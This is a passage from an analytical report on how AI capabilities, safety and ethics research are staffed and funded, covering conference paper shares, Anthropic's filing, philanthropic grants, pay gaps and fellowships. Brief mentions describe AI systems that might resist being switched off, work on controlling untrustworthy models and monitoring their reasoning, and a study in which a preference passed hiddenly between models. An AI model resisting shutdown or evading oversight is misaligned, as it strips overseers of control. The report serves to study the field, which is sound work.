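The 4.2% and 8.3% figures differ only because they cover different periods. The lower figure is an average over eight years, and safety's share never exceeded 1.5% in the first five. It is correct for the whole collection but understates the share of safety research the conferences publish now.

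These figures differ from ETO's 2% in how they define safety and which venues they cover. For 2019 to 2022, which falls within ETO's period, the conference study counted 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7%, so its narrower definition produced a lower share than ETO's. The 8.3% should be compared with this 0.7%, which gives a roughly 12-fold rise. ETO's 2% should be compared with a later ETO figure, but the revision makes that difficult. ETO's collection also includes large amounts of applied research, such as nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, few of which would appear at ICML. A surge of interest in frontier safety at three conferences can barely change a share calculated from almost two million articles.

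The 8.3% figure is the most useful one for the current state of academic machine learning. ETO's country data are better for comparing the United States with China, as long as both numbers come from the same edition.

### More safety papers, a smaller share of staff

The share of papers on safety can rise without a rise in the share of staff working on it. Technical safety staff roughly tripled between 2019 and 2025, according to the fitted curve in the 2025 headcount, while safety papers at the three conferences increased from 9 to 744. Higher productivity cannot explain this roughly 25-fold difference in growth. Many of the new authors work outside the organisations in the headcount, and others may now submit work to conferences when they would once have posted it online.

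When a company becomes more secretive about capabilities research, safety's share of its papers can rise while safety's share of its research staff falls. Suppose a company has 900 capabilities researchers, who publish 180 papers a year, and 100 safety researchers, who publish 20. Safety accounts for 10% of both papers and staff. Three years later, the company has 1,800 capabilities researchers but lets them publish only 90 papers a year, while 150 safety researchers publish 30. Safety now accounts for 25% of the papers but less than 8% of the research staff.

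The numbers are hypothetical, but Strauss and colleagues found some signs of the secrecy. Publicly available research appeared to decline between 2023 and 2024 across the institutions they studied, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Secrecy affects the conference trend much less, because the total number of accepted papers was growing quickly and universities have strong reasons to publish.

AI tools are also weakening the link between papers and human effort. NeurIPS ran a detector on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. In 28.2% of them, every passage appeared to contain AI-generated text. The same detector had flagged only about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, so the effect on the safety counts so far is probably small. If the effect grows, and if AI tools speed up some kinds of research more than others,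 the mix of papers could change even if people's jobs stay the same.

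## Following the money

Counts of staff and papers leave out compute, which is the largest cost of capabilities research. Budgets include it, but they are easy to misread because funders and companies report money at different stages. A foundation may pledge a sum to a cause one year, commit it to particular organisations the next, and pay it out over the following three. A company may sign contracts for computers that nobody has built yet.

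### Who pays for capabilities research

The most detailed accounts of a frontier company come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration form an American company files before selling shares to the public. Figures for 2025 came out first, in a leaked draft. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year, took in $4.6 billion in revenue and made an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Its operating costs were therefore about $12.7 billion, of which compute made up 58%.

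Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times that of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Research therefore accounted for at least $4.5 billion, or about $6 billion if it includes everything that did not serve customers. Some of that presumably paid for safety research, so spending on capabilities was lower by an unknown amount.

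Investors funded Anthropic's growth, but customers now cover most of its running costs. The company had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026.

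The investors get limited control in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These terms could protect an unprofitable safety budget but do not guarantee one. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not a safety body, and that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

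Anthropic's contracts for future compute are far larger than its current spending. The leaked draft put them at $518 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542–567 billion, plus up to $120.5 billion in deals with SpaceX and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres. Together these come to roughly the $800 billion that Mowshowitz reports. By November the total had reached $895.4 billion, according to Sacra, with only $69.8 billion due within a year and about half due in 2031 or later. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that a fall in demand would squeeze its margins.

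Some of this money also returns to the companies that invested it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, rent computers to it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic can spend an investment from one of them on renting that company's computers, so a total that includes both investments and payments to suppliers would count that money twice.

OpenAI spent more than Anthropic in 2025. According to press reports relayed by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of the costs went to Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute at $16.3 billion, up from $6.8 billion in 2024.

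Smaller developers divide their costs in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses the share-sale documents of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Research compute made up 45% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, while staff made up 15% and 23%. For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of company projections, from which it estimated that $4.1 billion of a $6.8 billion compute bill went to research in 2025. The compute bill in the filing was about 8% higher.

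The biggest sums come from the companies that build data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and their plans for 2026, reported by Fortune in October, total as much as $740 billion. Much of this capacity serves cloud customers, advertising systems and other ordinary business. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded frontier developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half.

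### Who pays for applications

Customers pay for most application building, and part of what they pay supports capabilities research. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. According to Sacra, 79% came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, together accounting for 74% of that year's revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the nine-month period.

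Some large customers build applications themselves. A start-up that sells a contract-review tool to law firms pays a frontier company for each request, then charges the law firms. Counting both payments as spending on applications would count part of the money twice. The start-up also faces the risk that its supplier will enter the same market. Spellbook, which makes such a tool, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

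Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, about half of it on applications. The estimate indicates the scale of spending but omits most of the wages of people who build tools inside their own organisations. An insurer, for example, pays the programmer who connects a model to its claims system from its ordinary technology budget and doesn't list that work separately in its accounts. Start-ups can run on venture capital for a few years before customers cover their costs, so a fall in investment would probably affect their application builders sooner than the insurer's.

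### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

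A few very large grants explain part of the jump. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Those last two grants total more than $138 million but average only about $58 million a year in spending. The annual totals therefore track the donor's new commitments, which are growing faster than safety groups' spending.

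*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists ten other funders and gives amounts for most of them. Many of its figures are estimates from public information. Its estimate for Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants is $400 million, higher than the organisation's own figure of $351 million, probably because it counts everything from two of the organisation's funds. The 2025 amounts total about $505 million if the lower figure is used. The amounts expected for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion. Both totals include some double counting because several of these funders give money to one another.

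The 2026 total is also much less certain. The bulletin reached its $350 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, by assuming that the second half of the year matches the first. Its $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion across all causes will go to safety. The foundation had announced $130 million in grants by the time of the estimate.

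Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025, and the bulletin forecasts about $20 million for 2026. The foundation's wider AI programme leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress in capabilities, so counting all of its AI grants as safety funding would overstate the total.

Public budgets are harder to follow because governments tend to announce totals for several years. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In 2024, Canada pledged C$50 million over five years for its own institute, an average of C$10 million a year. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that started in 2025 with more than £15 million. Its partners include a national research funding body, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, so anyone adding up funding by source could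 easily count the same grant under government, philanthropy and industry.

Frontier companies do not publish their safety budgets, but their staff costs can be roughly estimated. Anthropic's employee costs of $1.7 billion for one quarter, divided among about 5,300 people, come to $1.28 million per person a year. At that rate, the 373 safety staff whom Olson counted at four companies would cost nearly $480 million a year, almost as much as all the listed philanthropy in 2025. The true figure could be much lower if the other companies pay less, or much higher once compute is included.

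Safety work can also cost a company revenue, a loss that safety budgets don't include. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to safety in the whole year. Some of these customers may have broken only commercial terms and posed no danger, but a team that removes violators still reduces the income that pays its salaries.

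### Who pays for ethics research

Universities probably pay for much of the ethics research through ordinary salaries. A law professor who studies automated welfare decisions may never apply for an AI grant, so a list of AI funders would leave out that work. Public research councils add project money, such as the £31 million that UK Research and Innovation awarded in 2023 to a national programme on responsible AI.

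The largest recent pledge came from ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network. In October 2025 they announced Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. That averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to safety in 2025. The $500 million may include grants the foundations would have made anyway.

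Foundations' grant categories do not match the division between safety and ethics. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for meetings at which scientists from different countries discuss AI risks. The foundation put the first, $300,000 in 2025, under special initiatives, and the second, $150,000 in 2026, under a programme for democracy, rights and governance. Someone who sorted grants by programme title would probably count the second as ethics funding, although it supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

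| Payer | Amount | Year | Stage | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | up to $740 billion | 2026 | planned | Data centres, chips and other capital projects, not all for AI |
| OpenAI | $16.3 billion | 2025 | spent | Cloud compute for research and customers |
| Anthropic | $7.33 billion | 2025 | spent | Compute and infrastructure for research and customers |
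| Anthropic's customers | $33.2 billion | first nine months of 2026 | revenue | Use of models, and subscriptions |
| Businesses worldwide | $37 billion | 2025 | estimated spending | Generative AI, about half of it applications |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | committed | Technical safety, security and training |
| Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion | 2026 | expected commitments | The same |
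| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | 2025 | directed to recipients | AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2026 | outside estimate | AI safety |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2025 | awarded | Academic safety research |
| Four frontier companies | about $480 million | 2026 | calculated here | Safety staff, without compute |
| Canadian government | C$10 million | average, five years from 2024 | pledged | National safety institute |
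| Humanity AI foundations | $100 million | average over five years | pledged | AI's effects on people and society |

### Is the ratio really thousands to one?

People who want more safety research often say that the world spends thousands of times as much on making AI more capable. It is easy to get such a ratio by comparing unlike figures. For example, Anthropic's $895 billion in compute contracts is about 2,550 times the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed for 2025. The contracts spread payments over many years, while the $351 million is one donor's commitments for a single year. Much of the compute will also serve customers.

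The next table makes a fairer comparison by using a single year and changing one side at a time. The smaller safety total is the $505 million in philanthropy for 2025. The larger total, about $980 million, adds the estimated cost of safety staff at the four companies. Only Anthropic's research compute has a published estimate, so the third row assumes that OpenAI used about 60% of its compute for research, as Anthropic did. The last row multiplies the four companies' roughly 10,600 non-safety employees by Anthropic's cost per employee.

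| What counts as capabilities spending | Amount | Compared with philanthropy | With company safety staff included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $410 billion | 810 to 1 | 420 to 1 |
| All compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | $23.6 billion | 47 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | $13.9 billion | 28 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| Staff costs at four frontier companies, excluding safety | $13.6 billion | 27 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

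None of these ratios reaches 1,000 to one. The first comes close, but it counts warehouses and advertising systems as capabilities research and assigns the full cost of buildings that will last for decades to a single year. The staff ratio is also too high, because its numerator includes salespeople and lawyers and uses 2026 staff costs. If only a quarter of those employees did capabilities research, the ratio would be about 7 to one, or 3.5 to one with company safety staff included.

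The research figure leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. By one estimate, OpenAI used at least 10% of the world's AI compute and the five companies together used less than half, so they used at most five times as much as OpenAI. If their compute cost the same as OpenAI's and 60% of it went to research, they spent at most $49 billion on research, or 97 times the philanthropic total. This calculation is crude because it applies a year-end share to a full year's spending, but it suggests that research spending was tens of times the philanthropic total.

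The ratio may also be falling. Planned capital spending for 2026 is about 80% higher than spending in 2025, but donors' expected commitments are about three and a half times their 2025 level. The 2026 ratio would be $740 billion to nearly $1.8 billion, or a little over 400 to one, roughly half the 2025 figure. The fall will be smaller if donors miss their targets or safety groups take several years to spend the money.

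These ratios are poor evidence of how much safety research the world needs. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, while some useful safety experiments need little, so it would make no sense to aim for equal budgets. The case for more safety money depends on whether good projects go unfunded. Coefficient Giving gave a mixed answer in a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

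### What happens when one donor dominates

According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but few people can find and vet projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

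One commenter doubted this, because five well-known safety organisations could each have used another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that some organisations wanted to diversify their funders, others could not use more money well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some were waiting for its staff to review them. The employee also conceded that money from other donors was scarcer. A safety group that does good work can therefore run short of money because the main donor has not had time to review its plans.

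Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the listed philanthropic money in 2025. Its share would fall to around 56% in 2026 if every funder gave as much as expected. The organisation is trying to rely less on Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that provides most of its money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors, over twice as much as the year before, but that total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

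Grants run out after a fixed period, and a group that depends on one donor has few alternatives when they do. The Packard Foundation's two grants for the international dialogues lasted 12 months each, and the second was half the size of the first. A university can often keep a professor through a gap between grants, but a small non-profit may have to lay off its researchers. Longer grants reduce the problem, so Coefficient Giving's recent two- or three-year awards should help the recipients.

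The donor's priorities also influence which research gets done. Coefficient Giving now relies less on waiting for applications and more often chooses a gap, designs a project to fill it and recruits a founder. The projects it wanted in 2026 included a scorecard for AI companies, ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, and technology to check whether countries comply with an agreement on AI. To free staff for this work, it closed an open call for proposals. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

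This approach has advantages, because applicants do not necessarily propose what the field most needs and a slow committee can delay urgent work for months. But if a few grantmakers misjudge a problem, the whole field may neglect it, and researchers who hope for a grant have a reason not to point out the mistake. Donors with other priorities provide a partial check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, supports efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

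These donors have also had financial ties to frontier AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Sacra names Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic among the other investors. Funders that these investors finance or run provided about 84% of the listed philanthropic safety money in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which had made no safety grants by then, has its wealth tied up in OpenAI. These ties give safety groups that want to criticise frontier companies a good reason to look for money elsewhere. They don't establish that any donor favours a company, though, and an early investor may have sold or given away the shares.

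Safety funding could become more closely tied to the fortunes of AI companies. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible influx of new donors, and Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If much of that money reaches safety groups, a fall in one frontier company's share price could shrink their budgets just as competition pushes the company to cut its own safety work.

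### Does company money bias ethics research?

Critics of company funding often compare it with tobacco companies' payments to scientists. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made the comparison in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which examined computer science faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, as had more than half of those who worked on AI ethics. The study does not show whether the funding changed anyone's conclusions.

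Evidence from medicine suggests that funding can influence research conclusions. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. Much ethics research consists of arguments about principles or descriptions of people's experience, so there is no trial result for a sponsor to influence, but a sponsor can still affect the choice of subject. Consistent with that concern, Strauss and colleagues found that companies published far less on misinformation than universities did, although this finding covers the companies' own research and not the research they pay others to do.

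The best counterexamples are studies in which company researchers criticised their employer's products. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's system misclassified 21% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. But Gebru later left Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, which suggests that the freedom to publish such criticism depends on the employer and the subject.

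The terms of a grant may matter as much as who pays. In 2019 Amazon agreed to fund half of a $20 million programme on fairness in AI at the US National Science Foundation. The foundation alone chose the winners, so Amazon could not reject a critical proposal, but a researcher who hoped for a second grant might still have avoided criticising the company. Comparing company-funded and independent studies of the same product, as the medical reviewers could do with drugs, would test for bias better than counting grants. Ethics researchers seldom have several studies of one product to compare, partly because companies decide who gets access to the data.

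## Why people move between employers and kinds of work

Universities train most AI researchers, but companies now employ most of them. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. A researcher's employer often determines which models they can study and how much they can publish, so the choice of employer also affects how many people work on safety and ethics.

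### From universities to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, using publication records linked to US Census employment data. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The proportion of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of academics who moved to industry stayed there over the next five years.

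These rates can include new graduates as well as professors who resign. Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper, and many doctoral students hold paid university posts, so a student who publishes, graduates and joins Google can appear in the data as an academic who left.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave universities for industry. In Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that researchers about five years into their careers, with citations among the highest, were 100 times more likely to move than ten-year veterans with average citations. News reports and essays often repeat the figure without saying who is being compared. Because the two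 groups differ in both age and citations, the figure does not isolate the effect of being highly cited. It also gives no absolute rate. If one veteran in 1,000 left each year, for example, one in ten of the young, highly cited researchers would leave.

Companies may recruit researchers because of their publications, or because of abilities that would have attracted the companies anyway. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tested this by comparing people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points within one to three years. Companies evidently use academic conferences to decide whom to recruit. After a publication, female students and postdoctoral researchers were more likely to get a tenure-track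 university post, while men moved more strongly towards top firms.

Academics who move to industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with academics who changed universities, so everyone compared had chosen to move. Three years later, those in industry were writing 64% fewer papers a year relative to the others. Their patents had risen by 530%, though from a low base, since the chance of producing any patent rose by only 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce public research by about 1,000 AI papers a year and 2,000 papers in other areas of computer science.

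Neither study records the purpose of anyone's work. A fairness researcher who joins a company and keeps studying fairness looks the same in the data as one who starts training larger models. The results are strong evidence that researchers have changed employers, but only indirect evidence that they have moved from ethics or safety into capabilities.

### Pay, compute and the freedom to publish

The pay gap between industry and academia is widest among the highest earners. In 2001 an AI researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in academia, according to Akcigit and colleagues. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million in industry, excluding unexercised share options, and $392,000 in academia (all in 2015 dollars). The gap in dollars had grown fivefold, while among scientists in general it grew by 75%.

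Offers have since gone much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes the effect on new PhDs, whom companies once hired on more ordinary terms.

| Job | Annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher in academia, average | $87,000 | 2021, includes doctoral students in paid posts |
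| AI researcher in academia, 99th percentile | $392,000 | 2021, in 2015 dollars |
| AI researcher in industry, 99th percentile | $1.94 million | 2021, in 2015 dollars |
| Anthropic employee, average | $1.28 million | 2026, cost to the company, not salary |
| US federal employee on the main pay scale | at most $195,200 | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, most staff | at most £145,000 | 2026 |

Nobody seems to have collected comparable figures for safety non-profits, which range from well-funded research groups to people living on short grants.

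The average academic salary in the table fell by 22% in real terms between 2001 and 2021, but Akcigit and colleagues think this was largely because the field took in more students and part-time teachers. Average pay for scientists of all kinds barely changed. Comparing researchers who moved is a better guide than this average to what a typical researcher gains by leaving academia. Those who went to industry ended up earning 63% more than those who changed universities.

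Some researchers will give up part of the pay gain from leaving academia. Schneier and Sanders cite evidence that industry jobs which allow researchers to publish can attract them with salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs which don't. They want universities to compete on intellectual freedom instead of bidding for stars. This might work for many researchers, since 20% of the higher industry salary is about half of the average gain from leaving. But after the same discount, a researcher at the 99th percentile would still earn four times as much in industry as in academia.

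Access to computing power also draws researchers to companies. In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Academic demand for graphics chips from Canada's national computing service rose 25-fold in under a decade, and the service could meet only about a fifth of it. Researchers who want to study the behaviour of the largest models may only be able to do so at a company.

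It is hard to tell whether compute or pay attracts researchers more, because the same companies offer both. Akcigit and colleagues point to what happened after Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. The share of young academics moving each year to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed level. They argue that the large firms had the data and computers to exploit the new design. But they count a firm in this group only if it is at least 20 years old. Google, founded in 1998, would have reached that age around 2018, so part of the increase may come from Google being newly included. OpenAI and Meta were too young to be included.

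Some academics have avoided choosing between a university and a company by holding jobs at both. Companies used to let established professors keep a university post and go on teaching. Fortune found that professors disagree about whether this has become rarer since ChatGPT. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs became more common among AI academics after 2017, but their data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

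Academics can still take leave to work at a company, and this now extends beyond computer scientists. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas joined Google, all while on leave from their universities. Each had published on the economic benefits that very advanced AI might bring. This report counts research on AI's economic effects as ethics research, so frontier companies can attract people from that field too. The companies can give them data on model use that no university has, but also have an interest in the findings.

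### How fellowships bring people into safety research

People usually enter technical safety research through a short fellowship. MATS, the largest of the well-known programmes, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about three months. OpenAI staff supervise a group of MATS projects called the *OpenAI Safety Team*, where most fellows work with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' existing research. Topics include scalable oversight, control and security.

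The fellows' projects can produce real results. Anthropic describes one in which fellows used a model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, and it acquired the same preference, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. This happened only when both models came from the same base model.

Research fellowships are hard to get. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, which is an acceptance rate of about 6%. Applications rose 35% from the year before. Many of the short research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

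The programmes report good outcomes for the people they admit. The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, and Pivotal's come from its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

| Programme | Length | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | about three months | 80% of fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation |
| Anthropic Fellows | four months | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and more than 40% joined Anthropic full-time |
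| Pivotal | nine weeks | About 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months |

The three outcomes are not comparable. A Pivotal extension is more training, not a job, and an Anthropic fellow who joined the company did not necessarily join a safety team. The figures also don't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. A programme that accepts 3% of its applicants will choose people with good prospects, so it could report successful alumni even if it did nothing to help them. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, much as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers, would give a far better estimate of a programme's effect.

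Long-term results are even less clear. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compiles records on more than 600 alumni of several programmes, including over 200 from MATS and 11 from a small policy fellowship, but lists as an open question what share of alumni work in safety one, two or three years later.

Fellowships also influence which subjects the next researchers learn. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg sorted the projects offered by MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp by theme. Garg regards each project as a bet on what new researchers should work on. Mentors choose most of the projects, because fellows generally join research already under way. A subject with no senior researchers will therefore have few projects, and few juniors will learn it, however important it is. Garg's method measures only what programmes offer, though, and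 fellows can change subject afterwards.

### Many applicants, few supervisors

Garg had spent several months applying for safety jobs, mostly without success. Yet employers complain that they cannot find the people they need. These can both be true because most applicants are junior, and employers are short of people who can supervise them.

MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described a shortage that extra money doesn't quickly fix. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls. Organisations without spare supervisors therefore hire people who can already work alone, so juniors don't get the experience they need to become senior.

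Fellowships can hide the problem, because a supervisor can take more people in a year on short placements than in permanent jobs. Suppose 200 senior researchers could each supervise three juniors at a time. With four three-month rounds a year, they could train 2,400 fellows, about the number of fellowships expected in 2026. They could supervise only 600 permanent junior staff, and once those posts were full, new ones would open only as people left or became senior. The figures of 200 and three are invented, but there would be many more trained people than jobs with any similar numbers.

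The shortage of supervisors also makes employers cautious about whom they trust. The interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave little weight to academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students highly. Fellowships are therefore valuable partly as long job interviews, and people outside the existing network are at a disadvantage. Some employers wanted longer placements, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close direction. Others wanted four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

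AI tools may be further increasing the experience employers require. The interviewees found that experienced engineers noticed when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical hiring is consistent with that expectation. But if employers stop training juniors because AI does their work, they will eventually have fewer seniors to hire.

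The interviews help explain how the shortage works but cannot measure its size. MATS Research chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, summarised impressions without counting answers, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. It also runs a training programme and asks for donations, so it has a stake in the subject. Nobody had formally checked whether the predictions in its similar 2024 report came true, according to a reply to a reader who asked. Not every organisation lacked supervisors, and some large ones had the capacity to take on more people but could not get approval for the posts.

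New people may be most useful outside research. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes train researchers, despite broad agreement that other careers in the field are more neglected. The interviews partly support this. Employers wanted more people to manage projects and turn research into policy, and in governance the main gap was direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies existed or how officials make rules, and the interviewees thought candidates would have to learn much of this on the job.

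### Why concern about safety seldom changes careers

Safety would be a much larger field if researchers moved according to their stated priorities. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 524 who responded, 68% thought AI safety should have a higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey from 2016.

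The surveys defined safety differently, so the 21-point rise may overstate the change in opinion. The 2016 definition covered research aimed mainly at reducing risk rather than improving capabilities. The 2019 definition included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. These goals are easier to support because they also describe a better product. Only 17% of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted took part, though the researchers found no worrying sign of bias in who replied.

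Later surveys suggest that opinion shifted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which used a question close to the 2016 one. About 70% wanted safety research to have more priority. Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many researchers evidently support safety work without knowing its basic arguments, since only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources and resist being switched off.

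Far fewer people do safety research than support it. In the 2019 survey, 15% chose the highest level of familiarity with safety, defined as having worked on the topic. The question on support was about priorities for the field, and a researcher can want more safety research without wanting to do it. Researchers who change subject also lose pay and have a publication record that counts for less, while any reduction in risk benefits everyone. And with so few supervisors, many who are willing to switch could not find a post.

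People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they will do. In the same survey, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and someone in a mathematics department, for example, is unlikely to face that decision. Some employees have resigned from frontier companies over safety, but they are a small part of the workforce.

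Concern seems to have more effect when many employees can act together on one decision. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Signing required a much smaller sacrifice from each person than leaving would have, and the demand was specific enough for managers to grant. Employees who want more safety research in general have neither advantage, because no single decision would satisfy them.

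### Should a safety researcher join a frontier company?

For people who choose safety, the most disputed career question is whether to work for the companies that build the most capable models. When 80,000 Hours published anonymous advice in 2022 on whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, the experts it consulted disagreed.

The best argument for joining an AI company is that some safety work can only be done there. A change that makes a model less likely to give harmful answers must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, outsiders cannot study how companies manage these trade-offs in a working product. A good fix made inside a company can also reach hundreds of millions of users within weeks, while a published one may not reach any.

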